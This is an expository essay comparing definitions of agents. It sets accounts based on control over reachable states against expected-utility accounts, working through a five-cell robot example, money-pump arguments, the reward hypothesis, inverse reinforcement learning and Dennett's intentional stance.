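# Agency as control over reachable states, compared with utility-based accounts of agents

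## What a formal definition of an agent has to settle

An agent is a system that acts. The word has long been used in philosophy, economics, biology and artificial intelligence, but *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, found no agreed definition of it. The accounts it describes range from the weakest, on which every system that interacts with another is an agent, to the strongest, on which only systems with some degree of consciousness are. Formal definitions try to specify mathematically which systems are agents, and they fall broadly into two families. The older family defines agency by preference, so a system is an agent because it acts as if it maximised expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The other family defines agency by control, so a system is an agent because of the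 situations it can reach, the outcomes it can guarantee, or how much its actions affect what happens next.

Ordinary cases show why it is hard to separate agents from other things. A woman who walks down a hill to catch a bus is acting, but a rock that rolls down the same hill is not, even though it moves, knocks things over and ends up at the bottom every time. People disagree about the thermostat, which senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near a set value. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. The philosopher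 John Searle, in *Can Computers Think*, picked that sentence as his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* keeps the mental words but puts them in quotation marks: the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it so, and closes the switch.

A definition of an agent can distinguish a woman walking to a bus stop from a rock rolling downhill on any of three grounds. The first is what each can bring about, since the woman could stop, turn back or take another path, while the rock can go only one way. The second is behavior, since the woman steps around a puddle and runs when the bus pulls in. The third is preference, since she wants to catch the bus and the rock wants nothing. These grounds don't all give the same answer for a thermostat, which can do two things and does them reliably, but whether it prefers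 anything is disputed.

Many accounts of agency combine control and preference. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency with causal models, require that an agent has options to choose from, that its choice has consequences, and that it adapts, meaning it would choose differently if those consequences changed. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green, and he would probably leave it off if the grass didn't need water. They call adaptation the most important of the three conditions, so their account gives more weight to preference, even though the other two conditions concern control.

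### A robot in a row of five cells

Formal accounts share a small vocabulary, which a toy example is enough to introduce. A robot stands in a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it can move left, stay or move right. Walls stop it at both ends, and cell 5 is a trap that it cannot leave.

A *state* is a full description of the system's world at one moment, in as much detail as the model allows. Here the state is the number of the robot's cell. An *action* is one of the moves available in the model at a step. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. For this robot, each transition probability is 0 or 1. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the system takes given what it has observed so far, such as "move right until you reach cell 4, then stay".

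The *reachable set* Rₙ(s) contains every state that some sequence of available actions could lead to from state s within n steps. R₀(s) contains only s, and each further step adds every state that some action has a nonzero probability of reaching from a state already in the set. An *option set*, which economists also call a menu, is the set of alternatives open to an agent, regardless of which it prefers. The alternatives can be actions, policies or outcomes, so a reachable set is one kind of option set.

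From cell 3, one move takes the robot to cell 2, 3 or 4, and two moves take it to any of the five cells. Several of the nine possible two-move sequences end in the same cell. For example, left then right, right then left, and staying twice all leave the robot in cell 3. From cell 1, the wall blocks moves to the left, so the robot can reach only cells 1, 2 and 3. From cell 5, all nine sequences end in cell 5. The two-move reachable sets for cells 1 to 5 therefore contain 3, 4, 5, 4 and 1 cells.

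These numbers depend on how many moves the robot is allowed. With four moves it can reach every cell from anywhere except cell 5, so starting in the middle is no longer an advantage, and only the trap has a lower count. The count also doesn't depend on how likely the robot is to reach each state. Suppose the wheels slipped one time in ten and left the robot where it was. The chance of getting from cell 3 to cell 5 in two moves would fall to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, but the reachable set would not change. Empowerment, a measure of control in bits, is one attempt to take these probabilities into account.

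A larger omission is the robot's goal. Suppose cell 5 has a charger and the robot's only goal is to charge. Cell 5 is then the best place to be, even though it has the smallest reachable set in the row. The count also leaves out what the robot will do. At cell 3, a robot that always stays and a robot that always moves right have the same reachable set of five cells, although the first never leaves cell 3. The robots' movements don't necessarily reveal their goals, either. A robot that heads for the charger and a robot that always moves right both roll from cell 3 to cell 5. Their paths would differ if someone moved the charger to cell 4.

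### The standard view in the philosophy of action

Most philosophers of action have based their accounts on what the agent wants. Wittgenstein posed their central question when he asked what more there is to raising one's arm than the arm's going up. The most common answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry credits chiefly to Donald Davidson, is a cause of the right kind. On this view, behaviour is intentional action when a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it together make sense of the behaviour and cause it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would justify the trip too, and Davidson argued that only causation can explain why they were not the reason Larry went. Later versions add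 an intention between the desire and the movement, since a person can want clean teeth without ever going to the dentist.

The agent does not have to intend everything about an action. If someone flips a switch and the light alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also something that person did, because the same movement is intentional under the description "flipping the switch".

Expected utility theory represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities. Representation theorems give conditions under which a pattern of choices can be described as maximizing expected utility.

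Being caused by the right mental states is not quite enough to make a movement an action, as Davidson himself showed. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a second man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he never chose to. Some philosophers reply that an action must be sensitive to circumstances. A man who meant to let go would have moved his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, but the frightened man would not have. Harry Frankfurt similarly required that the agent guide the movement while it is happening. Both replies appeal to more than the mental states that came before the movement, so a theory that starts from desire also needs a condition about control.

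The standard theory may also demand too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, most defenders of the theory take beliefs and desires to be real internal states that represent the world, and Davidson thought that only humans had them because they require language. On that reading, neither bacteria nor thermostats are agents. Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism is less demanding, since it permits attributing beliefs and desires wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour. A defender of the standard theory can answer that it covers intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. Those simpler kinds then need their own account, which Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, holds is difficult to give for anyone who starts from human intentional action.

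### Four conditions for minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), started from single cells. They objected that the definitions then current in robotics and AI relied on undefined words such as "perception", "action" and "goal". They set three conditions for agency, individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and their definition adds that an agent adaptively regulates its exchanges with the environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) separates these into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has goals or norms, and steers adaptively.

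The boundary between an agent and its surroundings has to come from the system itself. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because an observer groups them, whereas a living cell produces the membrane that encloses it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

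Being the source of action proved harder to define. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. They then considered statistical influence of the system on its environment. That fails to separate a diver from someone who falls off the same cliff, because gravity dominates both descents and the two differ only for a split second at the edge. Their solution is a weaker notion, modulation. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that govern how each affects the other:

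dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is a part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change under the influence of both. The third is one-sided because, during some interval T, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions p, while the environment typically does not. For example, the diver's muscles change the condition from standing on rock to free fall. They concede as a weakness that the modeller often chooses which things to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

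Norms bring in the possibility of failure. A planet cannot fail to obey the laws of motion, but a bacterium can fail to find food. Steering is adaptive when the changes that the system makes to its exchanges with the environment help to keep some of its own processes going. Barandiaran and colleagues applied their three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Boundary of its own | Source of the activity | Norm of its own | Agent |
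|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten and the tremor are the most relevant examples for comparing control with preference. The kitten gets what it needs without bringing it about, and the tremor comes from the person but serves no norm. On this account, having a need met is not enough for agency, and neither is being the source of a movement.

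The thermostat fails because its norm comes from whoever sets the dial. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency, which would also exclude the five-cell robot with its charger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency on this view, because it takes the view to require metabolism. The 2009 paper is less restrictive, since it allows for self-sustaining organisation in habits or in patterns of neural activity. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive. Abel and colleagues treat the thermostat as an open case because they argue that all four conditions depend on a frame. A frame is a choice of where the agent ends, which variables to use in tracing the causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully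 pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

### Where the definitions disagree

One dispute among the formal accounts is whether control can be measured without naming goals. Counting the cells a robot can reach seems to require no goals, though a critic can argue that it does, because someone has to decide which differences between states matter. Suppose the robot also has a lamp that it can turn on or off with every move. The model now has ten states instead of five, and every set of states reachable in two moves doubles in size, including the one at the trap, but someone who cares only about the charger will say that the robot has gained nothing.

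Theorists also disagree about whether control counts when a system never uses it. The robot that always stays in cell 3 has plenty of potential control (what some available policy could achieve) but very little realised control (what its actual policy achieves). Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be capable of modulating its exchanges with the environment, but not to do so all the time. MacDermott and colleagues restrict the word "agent" to goal-directed systems that act, setting aside uses that include a completely paralysed person. Their restriction doesn't settle the robot's case, because the paralysed person lacks the options that the robot has but doesn't use.

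The remaining dispute is over who decides where the agent's boundary lies and which actions are available to it. The robot that always moves right has a motor that can turn either way, but its program never sends the command to go left. If the agent is whatever controls the motor, with the program as one policy among many, three actions are available. If the program is a fixed part of the agent, only one is. McCarthy ran into the same difficulty when he proposed that a machine's output is a deliberate action if different intentions would have produced a different output. The test requires changing the intentions while holding everything else fixed, and he observed that this separation is usually possible only in approximate models of the world. The same problem arises with physical scale. Barzegar and colleagues, who define agents by their capacity to model their surroundings, accept that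 an atom may count as an agent when described as a system of particles but cannot when described as a single unit.

This raises an older question about what "could have" means. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) characterises agents as systems that things can be "up to", and discusses the philosopher Helen Steward's view that even the simplest agents could not exist in a fully determined world. If Steward is right, a deterministic robot could never really have chosen between the states in its reachable set. MacDermott and colleagues require only that there is some sense in which a decision could go one way or another, even if it has causes and an observer can predict it. Formal accounts of control generally need only this weaker sense, which comes from the model's list of actions.

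## Agents as maximisers of expected utility

Expected utility theory starts from an agent's preferences among gambles. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that gives the conditions under which a single set of numbers can account for all of these preferences. Economics and artificial intelligence still rely on the theorem, and it is the main reason for thinking that an agent is a system that acts as if it maximised expected utility.

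### Four axioms and a theorem

A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. The agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and it is indifferent if both hold. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives the agent X with probability p and Z otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs four axioms:

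| Axiom | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Having no ranking of two lotteries at all |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p between 0 and 1 | Changing one's mind because both lotteries now include the same chance of something else |
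| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | An outcome so bad that even the tiniest risk of it is never worth taking |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome o such that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o).

We can derive utilities for the robot in the row of five cells from its preferences. We set the utility of a full battery at 1 and that of a flat battery at 0. If the robot is indifferent between a certain half charge and a gamble with a 70% chance of a full battery and a 30% chance of a flat one, the half charge has a utility of 0.7. Continuity ensures that such a gamble exists, and independence means the robot remains indifferent when the gamble replaces the half charge in any larger lottery. Every lottery is therefore equivalent, for the robot, to a gamble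 between a full and a flat battery, and the robot prefers whichever lottery's equivalent gamble has the higher chance of a full battery.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If u fits the robot's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with different zeros and degrees of different sizes. The robot's preferences can therefore show that going from flat to half charged raises its utility more than going from half charged to full, but not that a full battery has twice the utility of another outcome. The theorem also provides no common scale for comparing the utilities of two agents.

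Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts, each of which has an outcome for every way the world might turn out. If the agent would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it stays dry, and the prize is worth the same to it in either weather, then it treats rain as more likely than not. Enough comparisons like this, over events divided more and more finely, determine exact probabilities. Savage's axioms yield a unique probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to its scale and zero point. This suits a definition of agents well because it recovers a version of both belief and desire from choices alone.

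Neither theorem requires the agent to store a utility function. *On expected utility* discusses the view that people should act "as if" they maximised expected utility, unless they are making silly mistakes. A bird's choices among feeding sites could fit a utility function even if nothing in its brain corresponds to one. This makes the account easy to apply to very different systems, perhaps too easy, since some utility function fits any behaviour if outcomes are described finely enough.

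### What utilities add to a list of options

Suppose the robot is in cell 3 with enough power for two moves. A charger in cell 5 would fill its battery, and a weaker one in cell 1 would give it a half charge. The floor to the left is dry, but on the right the wheels again slip one time in ten, so the robot has a 0.81 chance of reaching cell 5. The robot goes right, because that has an expected utility of 0.81, against 0.7 for the half charge on the left. If its wheels slip one time in five, the expected utility of going right falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the robot should go left. The two choices have equal expected utility when the wheels slip about 16% of the time.

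Slipping doesn't change the reachable set, so the set alone cannot predict the switch. The utility account can predict it using only the robot's earlier choice between a half charge and a gamble. It also gives a reason to call a move a mistake, which the reachable set does not. A robot that keeps going right on the more slippery floor either has the wrong probabilities or is acting against its own preferences.

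### Money pumps

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent who violates them can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson illustrates this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job offer in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500 and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the more prestigious post in each pair pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A because C pays a lot more.

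The candidate starts with contract A. He pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid this by reasoning backwards. He knows that if he holds B he will pay to return to A, so exchanging C for B would mean paying to end up with A. Because he prefers C to A, he makes the first exchange, refuses the second and keeps C.

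Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep A and end the meeting. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, the dean offers him C. The candidate reasons backwards again:

1. At the last offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A.
2. At the second offer his real choice is therefore between B and C, and he would take B.
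3. At the first offer his real choice is between B and keeping A for $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays.

He has paid for a contract that he could have kept by refusing every offer. Foresight doesn't help him this time, because it leads him to pay.

Gustafsson gives money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. He concludes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to pay for nothing in some possible situation, however unlikely. This is a claim about rationality and doesn't define agency, because someone with circular preferences is confused but still an agent. To connect the claim to agency, someone could argue that capable systems will shed any preferences that others can exploit. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines that argument for advanced AI systems and concludes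 that it fails, although he thinks the way it fails helps to show how to model them.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the easiest of the four axioms to doubt. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against an orange. If she were indifferent, adding a cent to the apple would make her prefer it. But she may still be unable to rank them with a cent added to the apple or taken away from it. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it. If the apple and the orange had equal utilities, she would prefer the orange to the apple minus a cent. If their utilities differed, she would prefer one fruit to the other.

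This seems to expose her to a money pump. She swaps her apple for the orange, then swaps the orange for the apple minus a cent. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with something worse than what she started with. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the apple when she took the orange, so she refuses the apple minus a cent and keeps the orange.

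Any agent that follows the rule avoids exploitation without maximising a utility function, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. The rule never requires such an agent to act against a preference. The agent passes up an option only when it can later get something no worse, so it can always reach an outcome that the rule allows.

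Gustafsson objects that the rule gives weight to a sunk cost. By the time of the second swap the apple is gone, and the agent must choose between an orange and an apple minus a cent, which she can't rank. He holds that only the options still open should matter, so the lost apple should make no difference. He adds a principle of caution, which says that an agent should not pass up a sure thing if doing so might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything better. With these two principles he builds a money pump that works on anyone with a preferential gap.

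Let the agent hold an apple, and let its gap be wide enough that a cent or two makes no difference. Someone makes it four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the deal:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Pay two cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse, since it can't rank the apple against the orange minus one cent. At the third, the agent cautiously takes the orange, because refusing could leave it with the orange minus one cent and could not get it anything it prefers to the orange. The second offer is therefore a choice between the orange and the apple minus two cents, and the agent might take either. At the first, it pays one cent for an apple it could have kept for free, because refusing could leave it with the apple minus two cents and could not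 get it anything it prefers to the apple minus one cent.

An agent that follows the rule about past refusals escapes the money pump. After refusing to pay one cent it will not pay two, and after refusing the orange it will not take the orange minus a cent. It ends up with an apple or an orange and has paid nothing. Whether the pump works depends on whether the agent may take its past refusals into account. Gustafsson may be right that a perfectly rational agent would ignore them, and he argues separately against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. But a machine could follow the rule, and it is hard to see why that would stop it from being an agent.

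Defenders of the utility account can also reply that such a machine behaves as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen the orange over the apple, it acts as though the orange had been at least as good all along. This is true within one series of offers, but in a new series the same machine might choose the apple minus a cent over the orange, so there may be no single ranking that fits everything it does.

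Another worry about completeness is that nobody could rank every possible pair of options. Gustafsson answers that an agent needs only a way to produce a ranking when it compares two options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This removes the need to store every ranking, but it doesn't show that the agent's method can produce one for every pair.

### A recent defence of utility-based agency

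Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, adopt a utility-based definition that sets more demanding conditions than the theorems do. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. It needn't succeed every time, and they accept that real agents rarely calculate expected utilities.

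In one example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Exercise is worth +5 to her and getting wet is worth −10, so a walk is worth −5 in the rain and +5 if it stays dry. With a 0.8 chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She should take the bus if its expected utility is higher than −3.

Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions are broader. Some biologists count a self-sustaining memory as an agent, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook classes a thermostat as a simple reflex agent. Adlam and colleagues want to explain the kind of agency people exercise when they deliberate, and do not claim that the broader uses are wrong. They cite philosophers who tie responsibility to weighing alternatives, and an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when different actions led to different outcomes.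 They also cite a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any system capable of long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment.

To choose well across many situations, a system has to represent how each action changes the outcome, for example that rain makes walking worse. In principle, it could do without such a model and look up the best action for every situation in a table. But Adlam and colleagues argue that in a complex world the table would need an impossible number of entries, one for every combination of weather, bus times and goals. It would also be little help in a situation it didn't include.

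Their main result is that a purely quantum system cannot meet the three conditions. Modelling the world means copying information from it, and comparing actions means copying the model once for each action. Quantum mechanics does not allow a system to copy an unknown state. Suppose a device correctly copies the states 0 and 1. Quantum operations are linear, so if the device receives α0 + β1, it produces α00 + β11. Two true copies would be (α0 + β1)(α0 + β1), which also contains the terms αβ01 and αβ10. Even if the environment supplied unlimited copies, no quantum operation could always pick the better of two actions, because for some inputs it would carry out a mixture of both.

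These arguments support a narrower conclusion than the definition suggests. They give good reason to think that deliberation requires a model of the world and alternative actions, but less reason to think that it requires utilities. In the quantum argument, Adlam and colleagues set probabilities aside and assume that the agent is certain what each action will do. The obstacle for a quantum system is therefore that it cannot copy a model and compare actions, which a system with a single goal and no scale of utilities would also need to do. The argument against lookup tables likewise supports the need for a model of the world.

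### Whether every goal is a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. The field's version of the utility account is the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be well understood as maximising the expected total of such a signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) credit this assumption with many of the field's successes but argue that the field should handle it with more care.

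In a 2023 analysis, Bowling and colleagues took a goal to be a preference relation over outcomes. A reward function that depends only on the current situation can capture such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, γ-temporal indifference, which concerns how preferences treat delay. Anyone who uses such a reward function to express a goal has therefore accepted all five axioms, perhaps without noticing.

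Completeness excludes goals that involve values no one can measure on a single scale. Examples may include happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. Independence excludes some attitudes to risk, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with a pair of choices. In one version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

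Some of these limits apply to reward but not to utility in general. A utility function can assign a value to a whole history, including the order of events, while a reward function of this simple kind adds up values one step at a time. But incomparable values and Allais's choices are problems for both. Abel and colleagues recommend keeping reward where it works and staying open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints, logical conditions or several rewards kept separate.

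### Agents that learn and agents with parts

Expected utility theory might describe an agent poorly even if the agent satisfied every axiom. The theory keeps beliefs and goals entirely separate, but an agent expresses both in the same concepts, and learning changes those concepts. A child who wants to be a doctor may want something rather different once she knows what doctors do. Agents also pick up habits by trial and error long before they understand why the habits work. The theory determines which action is best given an agent's probabilities and utilities, but it doesn't explain how the agent came to have either.

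Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, tries to explain perception and action together. An agent predicts what it will observe, and when a prediction fails, it can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction that the agent is reluctant to revise. The agent maximises expected utility if information has no value of its own and the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's goals. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents active inference as a framework that covers the design of informative experiments and includes expected utility theory as a special case.

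Expected utility theory also has difficulty with agents whose parts have different goals, such as a company or perhaps a person. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under plausible assumptions, if a group of expected utility maximisers forms a single maximiser, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that can work for ten hours, and each values every hour of its work equally. If Ann gets h hours and her weight is w, the robot maximises wh + (1 − w)(10 − h). It works all ten hours for Ann if w is above one half and all ten for Ben if w is below it. At exactly one half, every division of its time has the same value. Tossing a coin would be fairer, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the value of the toss is the average of theirs.

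Defenders of expected utility can answer that the example is artificial. If each further hour were worth less to Ann and Ben than the one before, equal weights could lead to five hours each. Even if every hour were worth the same, both might agree in advance to a coin toss. But a weighted sum describes what the combined agent wants without explaining why Ann and Ben would stay part of it. The loser of the toss would have a reason to back out, and both would have had a reason to exaggerate their needs when they set the weights.

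Some critics therefore propose treating an agent as a coalition whose parts agree on how to make decisions. For example, two people can agree to share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a slice, so that neither gains by lying about what they want. The parts of an agent might similarly vote on goals or bid for the right to carry out a plan. The proposal is still a sketch, and it has no counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

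## Telling from behaviour whether a system has goals

A rock lying in a field maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. For any system, a similar function assigns 1 to every history in which the system does what it actually does and 0 to every other history, which makes the system a perfect maximiser. Preferences that come from such a function satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Since every system acts as if it maximised some utility function, this criterion can't distinguish a woman walking to a bus stop from a rock rolling down a hill. Defining agents by their goals requires a further test that a system can fail.

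### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Reinforcement learning has a practical version of this problem. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed using an agent's actions to infer the reward it is pursuing, a task now known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If nothing earns a reward, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal.

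Experiments remove only some of the ambiguity. Rewards, like utilities, have an arbitrary scale and zero point. This ambiguity, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls representational unidentifiability, is harmless because it doesn't affect behaviour. The observer can reduce other ambiguities by changing the environment, for example by moving the robot's charger. But no experiment can rule out the zero reward, because an agent that wants nothing may behave in any way, including as if it wanted the charger.

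*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines trivial rewards as those under which all policies do equally well. Excluding them is not enough, because it rules out the zero reward but not a reward for moving right, which the robot that always moves right maximises perfectly.

A great many other rewards fit too. Suppose an agent maximises its total reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable, an assumption that allows for behaviour that varies. For an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that would produce a given policy π:

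r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here π_t(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s at step t, γ is the discount on later rewards, and s′ is the next state. The function ν can assign any number to any state at any step, as long as it is zero at the end. Whatever ν adds to the reward at one step, it subtracts at the step before, so over a whole run everything cancels except its value at the starting state, which the agent can't change. Each choice of ν therefore gives a different reward but the same behaviour. The first term, log π, is larger for actions the policy was already more likely to take, so it rewards a system, even a rock, for doing what it already does.

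More data would not help identify a system's reward. In a numerical example, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) computes the best policy for a known reward, then searches for a reward that explains that policy. Even with complete information about the policy and about how actions change the state, the search finds a reward that leads to almost the same policy but is clearly different from the true one.

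### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett proposed judging whether a system has goals by whether it is useful to describe it as having them. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) concerns systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He contrasted three ways to predict what something will do. People taking the *physical stance* use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Those taking the *design stance* assume that it will do what its maker built it to do, which is how most people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. Those taking the *intentional stance* treat it as a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On this account, a system is an agent when the intentional stance gives better predictions of its behaviour than the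 other two do.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three kinds of case that Dennett used. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola instead of some other curve, while Newton's laws predict the curve. A computer that plays a game well is at the other extreme, and the paper's example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Describing it by its goal, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, is therefore no better or worse than describing its mechanism.

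This test excludes the rock, since "it wants to do what it does" predicts nothing until someone has seen what the rock does. But the result seems to depend on who is predicting. A physicist who could calculate the motion of every particle in a mouse could predict its behaviour without considering its desires, and a child who knows no physics might predict a rock's behaviour better by assuming it has desires. Dennett's *True Believers* describes two views of belief that could also apply to goals. Realists compare having a belief to having a virus, which is an objective fact about what is inside the person. Interpretationists compare it to having style or talent. If having goals is like having style, two observers could disagree about whether a system has goals without either having missed a fact about it.

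*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) accepts the sceptical conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a different objection to behavioural tests. If outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it becomes the definition of agency, and a good mimic counts as an agent. Dennett's defenders can reply that predictive success is objective, since anyone who bets that thirsty animals will head for water will beat someone who bets at random. This is a good reply to the claim that goals are arbitrary, but it leaves open how much physics the observer should know when comparing the stances.

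### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system has received and done so far to its next output. An *agent* is a utility function together with the assumption that the system pursues it more or less rationally. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the probability averaged over all the goals. If the observer starts out thinking that the two descriptions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

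P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This works as a test only because it averages over candidate explanations. Some device rule always fits a path perfectly, but it is one of a vast number of rules, so it gets only a small share of the prior probability. A goal explains the path better when there are few candidate goals and one of them fits well.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid of corridors that contained four coloured balloons. Each of the four agent hypotheses took reaching one of the balloons as the goal, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or more than 10¹⁴. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path under each description, so a lower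 number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Set off for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
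| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

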